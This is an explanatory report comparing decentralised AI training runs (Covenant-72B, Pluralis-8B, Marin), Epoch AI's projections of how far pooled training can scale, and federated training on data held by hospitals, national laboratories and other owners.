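In the run that produced Covenant-72B, participants divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 values and sent 64 from each. Every value they sent took 14 bits, of which 2 gave its rounded size and 12 gave its position in the block (2¹² = 4,096). The saving is

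(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) = 131,072 / 896 ≈ 146

A more efficient code could in theory store each position in about 7.4 bits, but Lidin and colleagues found it was not worth the extra processing. Participants sent one message every 30 steps, and in total sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had sent every value at every step.

### Covenant-72B

The company Covenant AI, working with researchers at the Canadian institute Mila, published Covenant-72B in March 2026. The model has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could join the training run without approval, but the developers expected each participant to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 data-centre chips, and few individuals own even one. The run therefore widened access much more for companies and well-funded groups than for hobbyists.

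Each round had 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time training. The share was lower for INTELLECT-1, even though its model was one-seventh of the size.

The link speeds that Lidin and colleagues give do not fit these times. A compressed update for 72 billion weights is about 2 gigabytes. At the stated limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, sending one update would take over two minutes, and fetching the updates of 19 other peers would take about ten. The times roughly match if the speeds are in megabytes per second, which is eight times faster. Peers could then download at up to 4 gigabits per second, far faster than most home connections.

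An open run also needs protection against peers who submit useless work or copy someone else's, especially since peers earn rewards for taking part. Covenant-72B used a validator, a program that scored updates and selected which to include. It tested some of the updates on a small sample of text to see whether they reduced the model's errors. It also checked whether each of these updates helped more with the text assigned to that peer than with other text. If it didn't, the peer had probably not done its own training, and the validator gave it a negative score. The system also rescaled updates relative to their median size so that one very large update could not dominate the average.

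On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round and the validator used 16.9 of them, out of a maximum of 20. The developers kept more peers active than they needed so that they could quickly replace any that left. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 identities on the blockchain over the whole run. They treat this as the minimum number of participants because an identity can change hands. But one owner might hold several identities, so the number of independent parties could be lower than 70.

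The finished model performed about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally and released in 2023. K2, in the table, is another conventionally trained model of similar size.

| Test (per cent correct) | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 32.7 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 44.8 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
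| HellaSwag (likely continuations of a text) | 70.3 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 63.3 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

The developers ran these tests themselves, but they also published the weights, so others can repeat them. Covenant-72B learned from little more than half as much text as LLaMA-2-70B, but this does not show that training over the internet is more efficient, because developers had better training text in 2026 than in 2023. The last part of Covenant-72B's training text also included examples of instructions and answers, which may have helped with some tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled. A controlled comparison would require training the same large model on the same text in both ways. The results do show that a model of this size can be trained with long rounds and heavy compression without ruining it, although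 LLaMA-2-70B was far behind the leading models by 2026.

Several parts of the run stayed centralised. Covenant AI chose the text and the design of the model. During the run, it lengthened the training schedule when fewer peers took part than planned, and reduced α from 1 to 0.65 when progress slowed. The developers separately carried out the further training that the chat version needed. Coordination depended on the validator and on Bittensor, a blockchain network that Covenant AI later broke with.

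Peers exchanged all their updates through storage accounts at one company, Cloudflare, so they didn't have to connect to each other directly, but an outage there could have stopped every peer from sharing its work. Recovery would have been fairly easy because each peer held a complete copy of the model, and Covenant AI published copies from during and after the run under a licence that lets others build on them. The remaining peers could have continued without Covenant AI if they had a new validator and another storage service.

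### Splitting the model between machines

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo require every participant to hold the whole model, which is why Covenant-72B needed such powerful machines. Pluralis instead gave each machine only a few of the model's layers. Text passes through the layers in order, and the error signals that guide learning travel back through them. Programs called trainers route each piece of text through the machines, favouring fast ones and avoiding any that have failed.

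The difficulty is that data now has to cross the internet several times for each piece of text. Pluralis-8B, which Pluralis trained this way, took pieces of text up to 4,096 tokens long and represented each token with 5,120 numbers. At 32 bits per number, each crossing for a full-length piece would send 671 megabits, which would take more than three seconds on a 200-megabit-per-second connection.

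Pluralis reduced this traffic about a hundredfold by restricting what the layers can produce. Apart from some fixed information about each token, which both machines already have, every layer's output must be a combination of the same 51 or so basic patterns. The sender can transmit about 51 numbers instead of 5,120, and the receiver can reconstruct the full output exactly. A crossing then takes about 0.03 seconds, plus the connection's delay. Doubling a model's width doubles this traffic but quadruples each layer's computation, so wider models need less bandwidth relative to their computing power.

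The restriction makes the signal easy to compress but leaves the model with fewer trainable weights. Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion, whereas an unrestricted model of the same shape would have about 12 billion.

Several machines hold the same layers and work on different text, so they also have to stay in agreement. Every 20 steps they average 5 per cent of their weights, and after 400 steps they have averaged all of them once. For a single layer, this reduces each exchange from about 10 gigabits to 0.5. The exchange runs in the background while training continues. If a machine simply replaced its weights with the average when it arrived, it would lose whatever it had learned in the meantime. It therefore adds only the difference between the average and the weights it originally sent:

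new weights = current weights + (average − weights sent)

### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis trained the model from 14 May to 23 June 2026 on 500 billion tokens. Contributors supplied 330 machines over the 40 days. Avraham and colleagues recorded 669 arrivals and 607 departures, counting a machine again each time it returned.

Each machine needed a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of system memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. This is much less than eight B200 chips, but more than a typical home computer has. Two high-end gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, made up 55 per cent of the contributors' cards.

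Anyone could apply, but the hardware was a barrier, and so was Pluralis's limit of about 60 contributors' machines at a time. People tried to join from 612 internet addresses, and 404 of them never got in. Successful applicants typically kept trying for 5.8 hours. A new machine then usually spent 500 steps, or about seven hours, catching up with the others before its weights counted in the average.

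Pluralis-8B processed 63 per cent as much text per unit of computing power as a conventional run on H100 chips. The comparison is approximate because the conventional run trained a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. Pluralis-8B processed about 170,000 tokens per second in total, a rate that would have required only about 26 H100s at the conventional run's efficiency. Many of the contributors' cards were idle more than half the time, partly because Pluralis kept spare machines in case others left.

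Pluralis compared the run with a second one on a dedicated cluster to see how unreliable machines affected the quality of training. The model on the cluster made slightly smaller errors, but Pluralis ran it for only 27,000 steps, against 60,000 for the main run. Both models had the same restricted layers, so the comparison does not show the effect of that restriction. Avraham and colleagues report that the restriction did no harm in tests on a model with about 1 billion weights, but a full-size unrestricted model would be a better check. Pluralis wanted to demonstrate the system, not to build a leading model, and it stopped the main run well short of the 154,900 steps in its training schedule.

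When a large group of contributors left the run at once, around step 40,000, the model's errors rose but returned to their previous trend within a few thousand steps without any intervention. In the smaller tests, training worsened only when fewer than about 85 per cent of machines completed the averaging.

That threshold depends on the method. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) tested a system in which each group of layers learns separately, so a machine doesn't have to wait for error signals from the others. In a small simulation, the model did almost as well with 86 per cent of updates arriving on time as with all of them, but quality fell sharply below about 60 per cent. They have not yet shown that the method works in a large run with many owners.

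Pluralis kept more control over its run than Covenant AI did, and Avraham and colleagues say the run "was not decentralized". A single admission service checked each machine and its software, assigned it to a group of layers and issued a temporary pass. Pluralis could exclude a contributor by refusing to renew the pass. Contributors could work only on the middle layers, while Pluralis ran the first and last groups on its own machines. Those two groups accounted for about 30 per cent of the pool's computing power, and Pluralis also had four machines in each of the five middle groups.

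Only Pluralis's machines calculated the averages. Using several protected the run against the failure of one, but not against Pluralis deciding to stop. In Szeląg and colleagues' terms, averaging took place at several points but had only one centre of control.

Pluralis did not have contributors calculate averages because, if one had left partway through, the other machines would have missed part of the update. It did have participants jointly store a directory of who was online and what they were doing, but lookups took nine to ten times as long once contributors joined.

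Avraham and colleagues write that with this design "no single party ever possesses the full weights", which they hope will let contributors share in the value of a model they built together. But Pluralis did possess the full weights, because it had machines in every group of layers. No contributor did, and if Pluralis had withdrawn, the contributors together could not have assembled a complete model from the parts they held.

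| Function | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting participants | Open registration on Bittensor | One service run by Pluralis |
| Deciding what enters the shared model | A validator selects updates | Pluralis's machines calculate the averages |
| Carrying the data | Cloudflare's storage | Direct connections, with saved copies in Pluralis's cloud storage |
| Choosing the text and design | Covenant AI | Pluralis |
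| Holding a complete model | Every peer | Pluralis only |

The two designs involve a trade-off between access and resilience. Pluralis split the model, which let people with a single graphics card take part but left each of them with a fragment that is useless alone. Covenant AI's peers needed far more expensive equipment, but any of them could have kept the model and continued training it.

### Marin and development in public

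A project can also share its methods and results without sharing control of its computers. Marin, which began at Stanford University in 2024, publishes its code, training records and data recipes as well as its models. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced Marin's largest run on 2 September. The model has 535 billion weights but uses 23 billion of them for each token, and Marin planned to train it on 18 trillion tokens by 1 December.

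Anyone can follow the run live. Marin's developers also publicly predicted the model's score on a standard test from runs 300 times smaller, so outsiders can judge how well the developers understand their own methods. Companies that train models in private rarely let others learn from their mistakes and successes in this way.

However, the foundation of Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, and Lori Huang donated the computing power. Open Athena, a non-profit, employs all of Marin's full-time engineers. Outsiders can study and reuse the work, but none of their machines are part of the run. If the donor or Open Athena withdrew, outsiders would have the published code and any saved copies of the model, but would need to find a very large number of chips to continue.

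### Which run was largest

Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest collaborative training run over the internet. Open Athena describes Marin's training run as "the largest open and live training run in history". Avraham and colleagues present Pluralis-8B as the first demonstration of its kind, though it finished about three months after the release of Covenant-72B. The claims seem to conflict because each developer uses a different category.

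A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active weight per token. The table uses this rule except for Pluralis-8B, for which Avraham and colleagues give a measured figure.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Source of the computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved contributors, up to 14 machines at once |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Open participation, at least 70 identities |
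| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | Pluralis and 330 contributed machines |
| Marin | 535 billion (23 billion active) | 18 trillion planned | 2.5 × 10²⁴ planned | One donor |

Marin's run used about five times as much compute as Covenant-72B, but it did not combine the computers of many owners. More machines joined Pluralis-8B than Covenant-72B, yet it used about one-fifteenth of the compute, so the number of participants is a poor guide to the size of a run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical run that would link data centres over thousands of kilometres and use about 100,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

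## Projections of how large pooled training can become

Covenant-72B used a small fraction of the compute behind the leading companies' models. Whether projects that pool many owners' computers can catch up depends on how fast their runs grow and how many computers they can attract. The most detailed estimate, *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by the research group Epoch AI, concludes that pooled training at the frontier's scale is probably feasible, but that developers are unlikely to assemble enough compute for it this decade.

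### Epoch AI's calculation

In December 2025, Epoch AI put the largest decentralised runs at up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than models such as xAI's Grok 4. Decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year by Epoch AI's estimate, while frontier runs were growing about 5 times a year. If both trends held, the gap would shrink fourfold each year (20/5). The number of years needed to close a gap of G would be

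t = ln G / ln 4

A 1,000-fold gap in training compute would close in 5.0 years, but Epoch AI estimates five and a half, which fits a gap of about 2,000-fold. The real gap may have been close to that. Psyche Consilience, the largest run on Epoch AI's list, trained 40 billion weights on 1.2 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, it used 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,700 times less than the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 implied by Epoch AI's earlier study of linked data centres.

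The time needed to catch up depends more on the growth rates than on the size of the gap. Doubling the gap adds only six months. If decentralised runs grew tenfold a year instead of twentyfold, catching up would take 10 years, and at fivefold a year they would never catch up.

Epoch AI does not expect slow connections to stop this growth soon. It estimates that smaller messages would have let INTELLECT-1's developers train a model 8 times larger over the same connections. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the model, so that run would use 64 times as much compute. Exchanging data while training continues could allow the model to double in size again, which would quadruple the compute. Together these changes would permit a run with 256 times INTELLECT-1's compute, or about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. However, in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*,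 Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil described the internet as too slow and unreliable for frontier training. Covenant-72B only partly supports the optimistic view, since it used 8 times as much compute as INTELLECT-1.

### Where the computers might come from

Epoch AI's main doubt is about the supply of computers. It considers three precedents, beginning with Folding@home, a project in which volunteers' computers simulate how proteins fold. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Folding@home reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A network that kept this up for 100 days could perform

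2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is similar to the compute used for GPT-4 or Llama 3, but the estimate assumes that a brief peak would last and that no capacity would be wasted. Meta used only about 40 per cent of its chips' capacity when it trained Llama 3 405B, and at that rate the total would be about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Volunteers also worked on separate simulations, so their computers needed to exchange far less data than machines training one model.

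The batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues give imply that Covenant-72B trained for about 80 days at an average of 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, or 3 per cent of Folding@home's peak. Epoch AI's figure for the same network is 13 times higher, perhaps because it is based on the chips' theoretical maximum speed.

Bitcoin shows how much equipment people will supply if they are paid. Epoch AI values the machines that run it at roughly $30 billion. These machines are useless for training AI, but the same money would buy a one-gigawatt AI data centre capable of a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

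Companies that build pooled-training networks compare electricity use instead, which gives a more impressive result. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024), an essay published by Pluralis, estimates that Bitcoin drew 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times as much as the 350,000 AI chips Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would draw. Gensyn's *GPT@home* adds the example of Ethereum, which at its peak ran on several million graphics cards, hardware that can train AI models.

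Electricity is a misleading measure here because AI chips cost far more per watt than Bitcoin machines. Epoch AI's study of linked data centres estimated that 10 gigawatts would cost about $240 billion for buildings and chips. At that price, 17 gigawatts would cost about $410 billion, nearly 14 times the value of Bitcoin's equipment.

The third possible source is idle AI chips. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million NVIDIA H100s worldwide in late 2025, and the largest data centre had about 300,000, or 2 per cent. A pooled run would need only a small share of the total to match it. But the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own data centres that can supply enough compute for frontier models. If a pooled run relied on their spare chips, a few owners could halt it by taking the chips back for their own customers.

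### Limits on growth

Adding participants also makes training less efficient. In the experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one node to eight with DiLoCo, the method behind INTELLECT-1, had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase did the same, the penalty for N nodes would be

1.5^(log₈ N)

The penalty is about 1.8 for 20 nodes and 6 for 10,000. A penalty of 6 would add 1.3 years to the catch-up time and raise the share of the world's AI chips needed to match the largest data centre from 2 per cent to about 11 per cent. The estimate for 10,000 nodes is very uncertain because it is extrapolated from a result for eight nodes, and newer methods may reduce the penalty. A network can also reduce it by using fewer, larger nodes, but then fewer people can take part.

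Epoch AI concludes from the Folding@home and Bitcoin comparisons that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. With longer training, their runs could use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. It suggests that the current growth could therefore last three to six years, but this seems to be a mistake. The runs grow 20-fold a year, so a 50-fold increase would take 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase 2.8 years. Three to six years would be right for fourfold annual growth, which is the rate at which the gap shrinks.

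The correction strengthens Epoch AI's doubts. Even with the higher limit, decentralised runs would stop growing while they were still about 20 times smaller than frontier runs, and the gap would then widen again.

### The estimate after the 2026 runs

Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 some 15 months earlier. That is growth of about 5 times a year, no faster than Epoch AI assumed for the frontier. Two runs can't establish a trend, but the later runs of 2026 show no sign of faster growth. Pluralis-8B was much smaller than Covenant-72B, and BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026), a conference press release, mentions another run with 8 billion weights that cost only $6,500.

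0G Labs (2026) says it trained a decentralised model with 107 billion weights in July 2025. The size of the run also depends on the number of training tokens. It would have used 7 × 10²³ FLOP with 1.1 trillion tokens, which is more than Covenant-72B used, but only 6 × 10²² FLOP with 100 billion.

The frontier may also be closer than Epoch AI thought. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pre-training record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), responding to similar figures from OpenAI. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to a Chinese report on the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the total includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks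 and learns from rewards.

Anthropic says it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but the strongest may have used more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, considered 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Fable 5 and guessed 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a larger model due to begin training in January 2027. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals, so other companies may need more compute.

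The table compares Covenant-72B with each of these figures. The last column uses Epoch AI's growth rates, which the 2026 runs did not match.

| Frontier model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Covenant-72B | Years to catch up if the gap shrinks fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most 2026 Claude models | under 10²⁶ | under 210 | under 3.9 |
| Fable 5, Nesov's figure | 3 × 10²⁶ | 630 | 4.7 |
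| Grok 4, Epoch AI's estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,050 | 5.0 |
| Anthropic's next larger model, Nesov's guess | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 3,200 | 5.8 |

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be expensive for volunteers but not for a network on Bitcoin's scale. Covenant-72B used an average of about 135 chips. At the same speed per chip, completing 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would take about 23,000 chips. At Epoch AI's price of $3 million for a rack of 72 similar chips, the hardware would cost about $1 billion. If the chips were in groups of eight, training would be less efficient, which could raise the cost to over $4 billion.

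Frontier runs may not keep growing fivefold a year. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. If frontier runs stayed at that level, decentralised runs growing fivefold a year would match them in just over three years.

### Why equal compute would not mean equal models

Matching a frontier run's compute would not be enough to match its model. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and companies keep many of these secret. If a company's methods get three times as much from each operation, a 210-fold gap in raw compute becomes a 630-fold gap in effective compute.

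The usual formula for training compute also leaves out reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on an index that combines many tests. OpenAI's o3 had a worse pre-training loss than GPT-4.5 but scored 149 to GPT-4.5's 137. A decentralised project could therefore match a company's pre-training and still produce a much weaker model.

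However, reinforcement learning may be easier to distribute than pre-training. Much of the work is running the model to produce attempts at a task, which each machine can do alone with a slightly outdated copy. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect combined the output of more than 800 nodes to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights. The nodes that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. But Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally. Good results also depend on training environments, which contain the tasks and scoring rules and which pooling chips does not supply. Anthropic has thousands of these environments.

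A single training run also accounts for only part of a leading company's spending on compute. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it to run experiments and generate training data. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that 44 per cent of OpenAI's compute went to inference. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a 10²⁷ FLOP run would have occupied around half of them for three months. Decentralised projects have to persuade chip owners to give up similar uses of their chips. They also need someone to pay for inference on the finished model, and a larger model costs more to run.

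Companies can use their own AI to improve their methods too. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Boston 25 News) reports that Anthropic withheld details about the causes of the increase, partly to avoid helping others go faster.

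Some of this know-how still spreads. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from the leaders' models and methods. Decentralised projects can learn from them too, which would let them produce better models without larger training runs. But they would then depend on the leading companies for progress.

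### The optimists' case

Long argues that the extra cost of decentralised training matters little if it produces the best model, because users will choose that model and pay enough to cover the cost. He expects paid networks to eventually assemble far more compute than any company can. Meanwhile, smaller networks could earn money by adapting existing models to narrow uses. Gensyn likewise proposes to reward early contributors with digital tokens that may rise in value, since volunteers who bear all their own costs will supply only a limited amount of compute.

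Both companies have a commercial interest in this forecast. Gensyn is building infrastructure for such networks, and Pluralis wants to compete with the "emerging oligopoly" of model providers. Both also acknowledge serious obstacles. Long concedes that volunteer computing peaked at about a hundredth of what Meta planned to buy in one year. Gensyn warns that rewards can attract more computers than anyone needs, and that a network must detect false claims of work without relying on one party.

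Some supporters of decentralised training claim more than the evidence supports. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) argues that decentralised training has overcome every major objection, and describes Pluralis's June run as using thousands of graphics processors, although Pluralis counted only 330 contributed machines.

Decentralised training could be worthwhile even if it doesn't catch up with the frontier. BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded to Epoch AI's estimate by calling decentralised training a "political technology" because it lets people outside the largest technology companies take part in AI development. Epoch AI expects it to produce larger open-weight models, though still behind the frontier.

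### Results that would change the projection

A decentralised run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2027 would use 20 times as much compute as Covenant-72B did a year earlier, which would return growth to Epoch AI's trend. If the largest run by then uses only 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compute will have grown fivefold in a year. The frontier is growing at the same rate, so decentralised training would not catch up at that pace.

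A controlled comparison with about 1,000 nodes would show whether the efficiency penalty is close to the 3.8 that Epoch AI's extrapolation implies. If the penalty were much smaller, networks of modest machines would be a more realistic alternative to a few large clusters. The projection would also need to change if a decentralised project used reinforcement learning to make gains like those between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, because it could then improve its models substantially without a much larger pre-training run.

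## Experiments with data that stays with its owners

Large AI companies have most of the computing power, but hospitals, laboratories and speakers of smaller languages hold data that those companies cannot easily get. "Decentralised data" can refer to three different arrangements:

- Data that stays in place: each owner trains a model on its own records and shares only what the model has learned.
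- Data under joint control: the people it comes from decide together who may use it, wherever the files are.
- Data from more communities: volunteers collect text and speech in neglected languages, often on a single server.

Keeping data in place or under joint control mainly protects privacy and bargaining power. Collecting data from more communities does more to widen access. None of these three approaches adds much resilience during training, but owners who keep their data can use it again if a service disappears.

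### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning at Google. They wanted to train models on what people type and photograph on their phones without collecting it. In their method, federated averaging, the server averages the weights that participants return after each round of local training, and participants with more data count for more:

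w′ = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_K w_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

Here w_k is a weight after participant k's training and n_k is that participant's number of examples. Suppose three hospitals start a round with a weight of 0.50:

| Hospital | Records | Weight after local training | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| B | 300 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| C | 600 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Shared model | 1,000 | | 0.60 |

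The server does the same for every other weight, and the next round begins. Training on Hospital A's data raised its own copy of the weight by 0.40 but moved the shared value by only 0.04. If A is a children's hospital, the shared model may work poorly for its patients.

DiLoCo, the method used to train INTELLECT-1, uses almost the same training round. The main difference is that developers using DiLoCo can give every participant a similar mixture of text, while a hospital can train only on its own patients' data.

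### What the updates reveal

The average reveals some information. Hospital A can subtract its own 0.09 from 0.60, divide by the other two hospitals' 90 per cent share of the records and learn that they averaged 0.57. With only two hospitals, each could calculate the other's weights exactly.

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) showed that a participant who follows all the rules can sometimes reconstruct other participants' text from the combined update to a language model. The method recovered up to 80.2 per cent of the sentences word for word, in conditions where earlier methods recovered none. Each participant in the tests calculated a single gradient per round, so the usual practice of training for many steps between exchanges may make recovery harder. Encryption that shows the server only the combined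 update would not stop this attack, because the attacker uses that same update.

Differential privacy is a stronger defence. It limits each record's influence and adds random noise, so the result would be almost as likely if any one record were missing. The noise makes the model less accurate. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have demonstrated better versions only in controlled settings, and that nobody has validated a way to measure leakage from the largest systems in use.

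### How much quality federated training loses

In *Photon*, Sani, Iacob and colleagues (2024) trained language models with up to 7 billion weights from scratch. To train the largest, sites in Utah, Texas, Quebec and Maharashtra each used eight H100 chips, and a server in England coordinated them. The federated model had a perplexity of 13.8, compared with 16.6 for a conventionally trained one. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

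This does not show that keeping data apart improves a model. Sani and colleagues split one public collection of web text at random, so every site had much the same data. They attribute the better score partly to training settings that made conventional training unstable. The federated model also needed nearly twice as much computing time as the conventional one to reach the same perplexity. It finished sooner only because the comparison assumed a 10-gigabit-per-second link, on which the conventional run would spend two-thirds of its time exchanging data. In a separate test, the sites had different kinds of text, such as academic papers and books. Training still worked well when every site joined every round, but progressed less steadily when only some did.

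Federated training can severely reduce a model's quality when the data is split among many small owners. In *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training*, Großer, Heuer and colleagues (2026) divided eight kinds of text among 800 simulated owners, each with about 1,000 short passages. A model trained on all the text together had a perplexity of 89 (lower is better), while 26 federated versions ranged from 216 to 384. These models had only 16 million weights, so we can't predict from them how much quality a modern system would lose.

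In the same experiment, after further training on standard language tasks, the federated models scored between 50.0 and 53.1, and the pooled model scored 51.9. Models that had skipped the original training did about as well. Developers who test models only after this further training might therefore overlook the loss from federated training.

Results from real institutions are more encouraging, although the benefit is narrow. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) used 122,251 intensive-care stays from three American health systems. Its model reads a patient's record as a sequence of coded events, such as laboratory results and drug doses, and helps to predict 12 outcomes, including death in hospital. The score is the probability that the model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who does not, so guessing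 would score 0.5. A model trained on the pooled records scored between 0.790 and 0.808 at the three sites, and federated averaging scored 0.011 to 0.024 less.

However, a health system that trained only on its own records did at least as well as the federated model. Even pooling the records raised the average score by only 0.013 over local training. Federated training helped most where local data was scarce. A model trained at the other two sites generally beat one trained on a small local sample, but local models caught up after about 3,000 patients. Federated training therefore improves access for a small or new hospital, while a large one has little reason to join except to help others. Experts also had to convert all the records to a common format first, a step federated learning does not remove.

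Sherpa.ai's *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026) reports that language models fine-tuned with federated learning answered medical and financial questions almost as well as models trained on pooled data, and better than models trained at a single institution. Sherpa.ai sells a federated learning platform, and it simulated the institutions in its test by dividing up existing datasets.

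### Use on secret data

The three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, have taken federated training beyond the pilot stage. Each has data it cannot easily share, even with the other two, and commercial models answer many of their specialist questions badly. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) describes their prototype, Chandler, which they built by exchanging weights under a formal memorandum. According to Kotevska and colleagues, the laboratories have since used the system on classified machines to train models on proprietary data from all three.

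To test the system, the laboratories divided 2 billion tokens of recent scientific papers equally among themselves. *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) reports that training a model with 8 billion weights took 28 hours across the three sites, compared with 45 hours on the pooled papers and 15 hours on Sandia's third alone. Carlson does not compare the models' quality, so the test shows that the method is practical but not how much quality is lost by using it.

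In another project, Kotevska and colleagues used four American supercomputers, each with data on different tasks, to adapt a 7-billion-weight model to chemistry. The shared model made smaller errors than any site's own model, but they again did not compare it with a model trained on the pooled data.

Both projects relied on one central server, and every site had to stay synchronised with it. If three sites are each independently available 95 per cent of the time, all three are available at once only 86 per cent of the time. Kotevska and colleagues identify this need for synchronisation as the main source of failures and wasted time at large scale. Joint training is therefore less resilient than training alone, although each site that receives the finished weights can keep using them if the others leave.

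Kotevska and colleagues write that federations fail mostly because institutions do not coordinate, and that contracts and approvals often take longer than the technical work. Kryś and colleagues hope that training without moving data will make large private collections available and let countries cooperate while keeping control of their own data. Poor coordination and slow approvals make that harder, and owners who can legally share weights still need a reason to do so.

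### Parts that owners can withdraw

Federated averaging mixes everyone's contributions into the same weights, so an owner who leaves cannot take its contribution back. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, keep the contributions separate:

1. The coordinator trains a model on public text and gives every owner a copy.
2. Each owner adds a new part, called an expert, and trains it on private data while the public model stays fixed.
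3. Each owner also trains an entry for the router, the component that decides which experts process each token.
4. The coordinator puts all the experts and router entries into one model.

Owners don't need to contact one another and can work at different times, so a delay at one does not hold up the others. Because every expert was trained to work with the same public model, the experts can also work with one another. If an owner later withdraws, the operator can delete its expert and router entry without retraining the model. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its results on unrelated tests changed little.

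They compared a version with three private experts with models trained on all the data together:

| Test (score out of 100) | Public model | FlexOlmo | Pooled, same compute but half the data | Pooled, all the data and twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 36.9 | 47.8 | 46.3 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | 8.1 | 50.7 | 49.4 | 53.4 |
| Programming | 1.0 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 27.0 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 57.0 | 59.9 | 57.8 | 63.1 |

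FlexOlmo improved by 10.9 points, about three-quarters of the 14.6 points gained by pooling all the data and using twice the compute. It came close to the pooled model's gain in mathematics but fell more than a third short in programming. Shi and colleagues partly simulated the "private" data, assembling it from sources such as web pages and open-access papers. Real owners' data may be messier and overlap more.

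FlexOlmo trains each expert only against the public model, not the other experts. A later paper, *DistMoE* (2026), reports that the resulting routers are not good enough at choosing among all the subjects. The full FlexOlmo model also takes much more computation to run, because it uses 20 billion weights for each token, against 7 billion for the public model. *FlexMoRE* (2026) compressed the experts and matched or improved most scores with a third of the memory.

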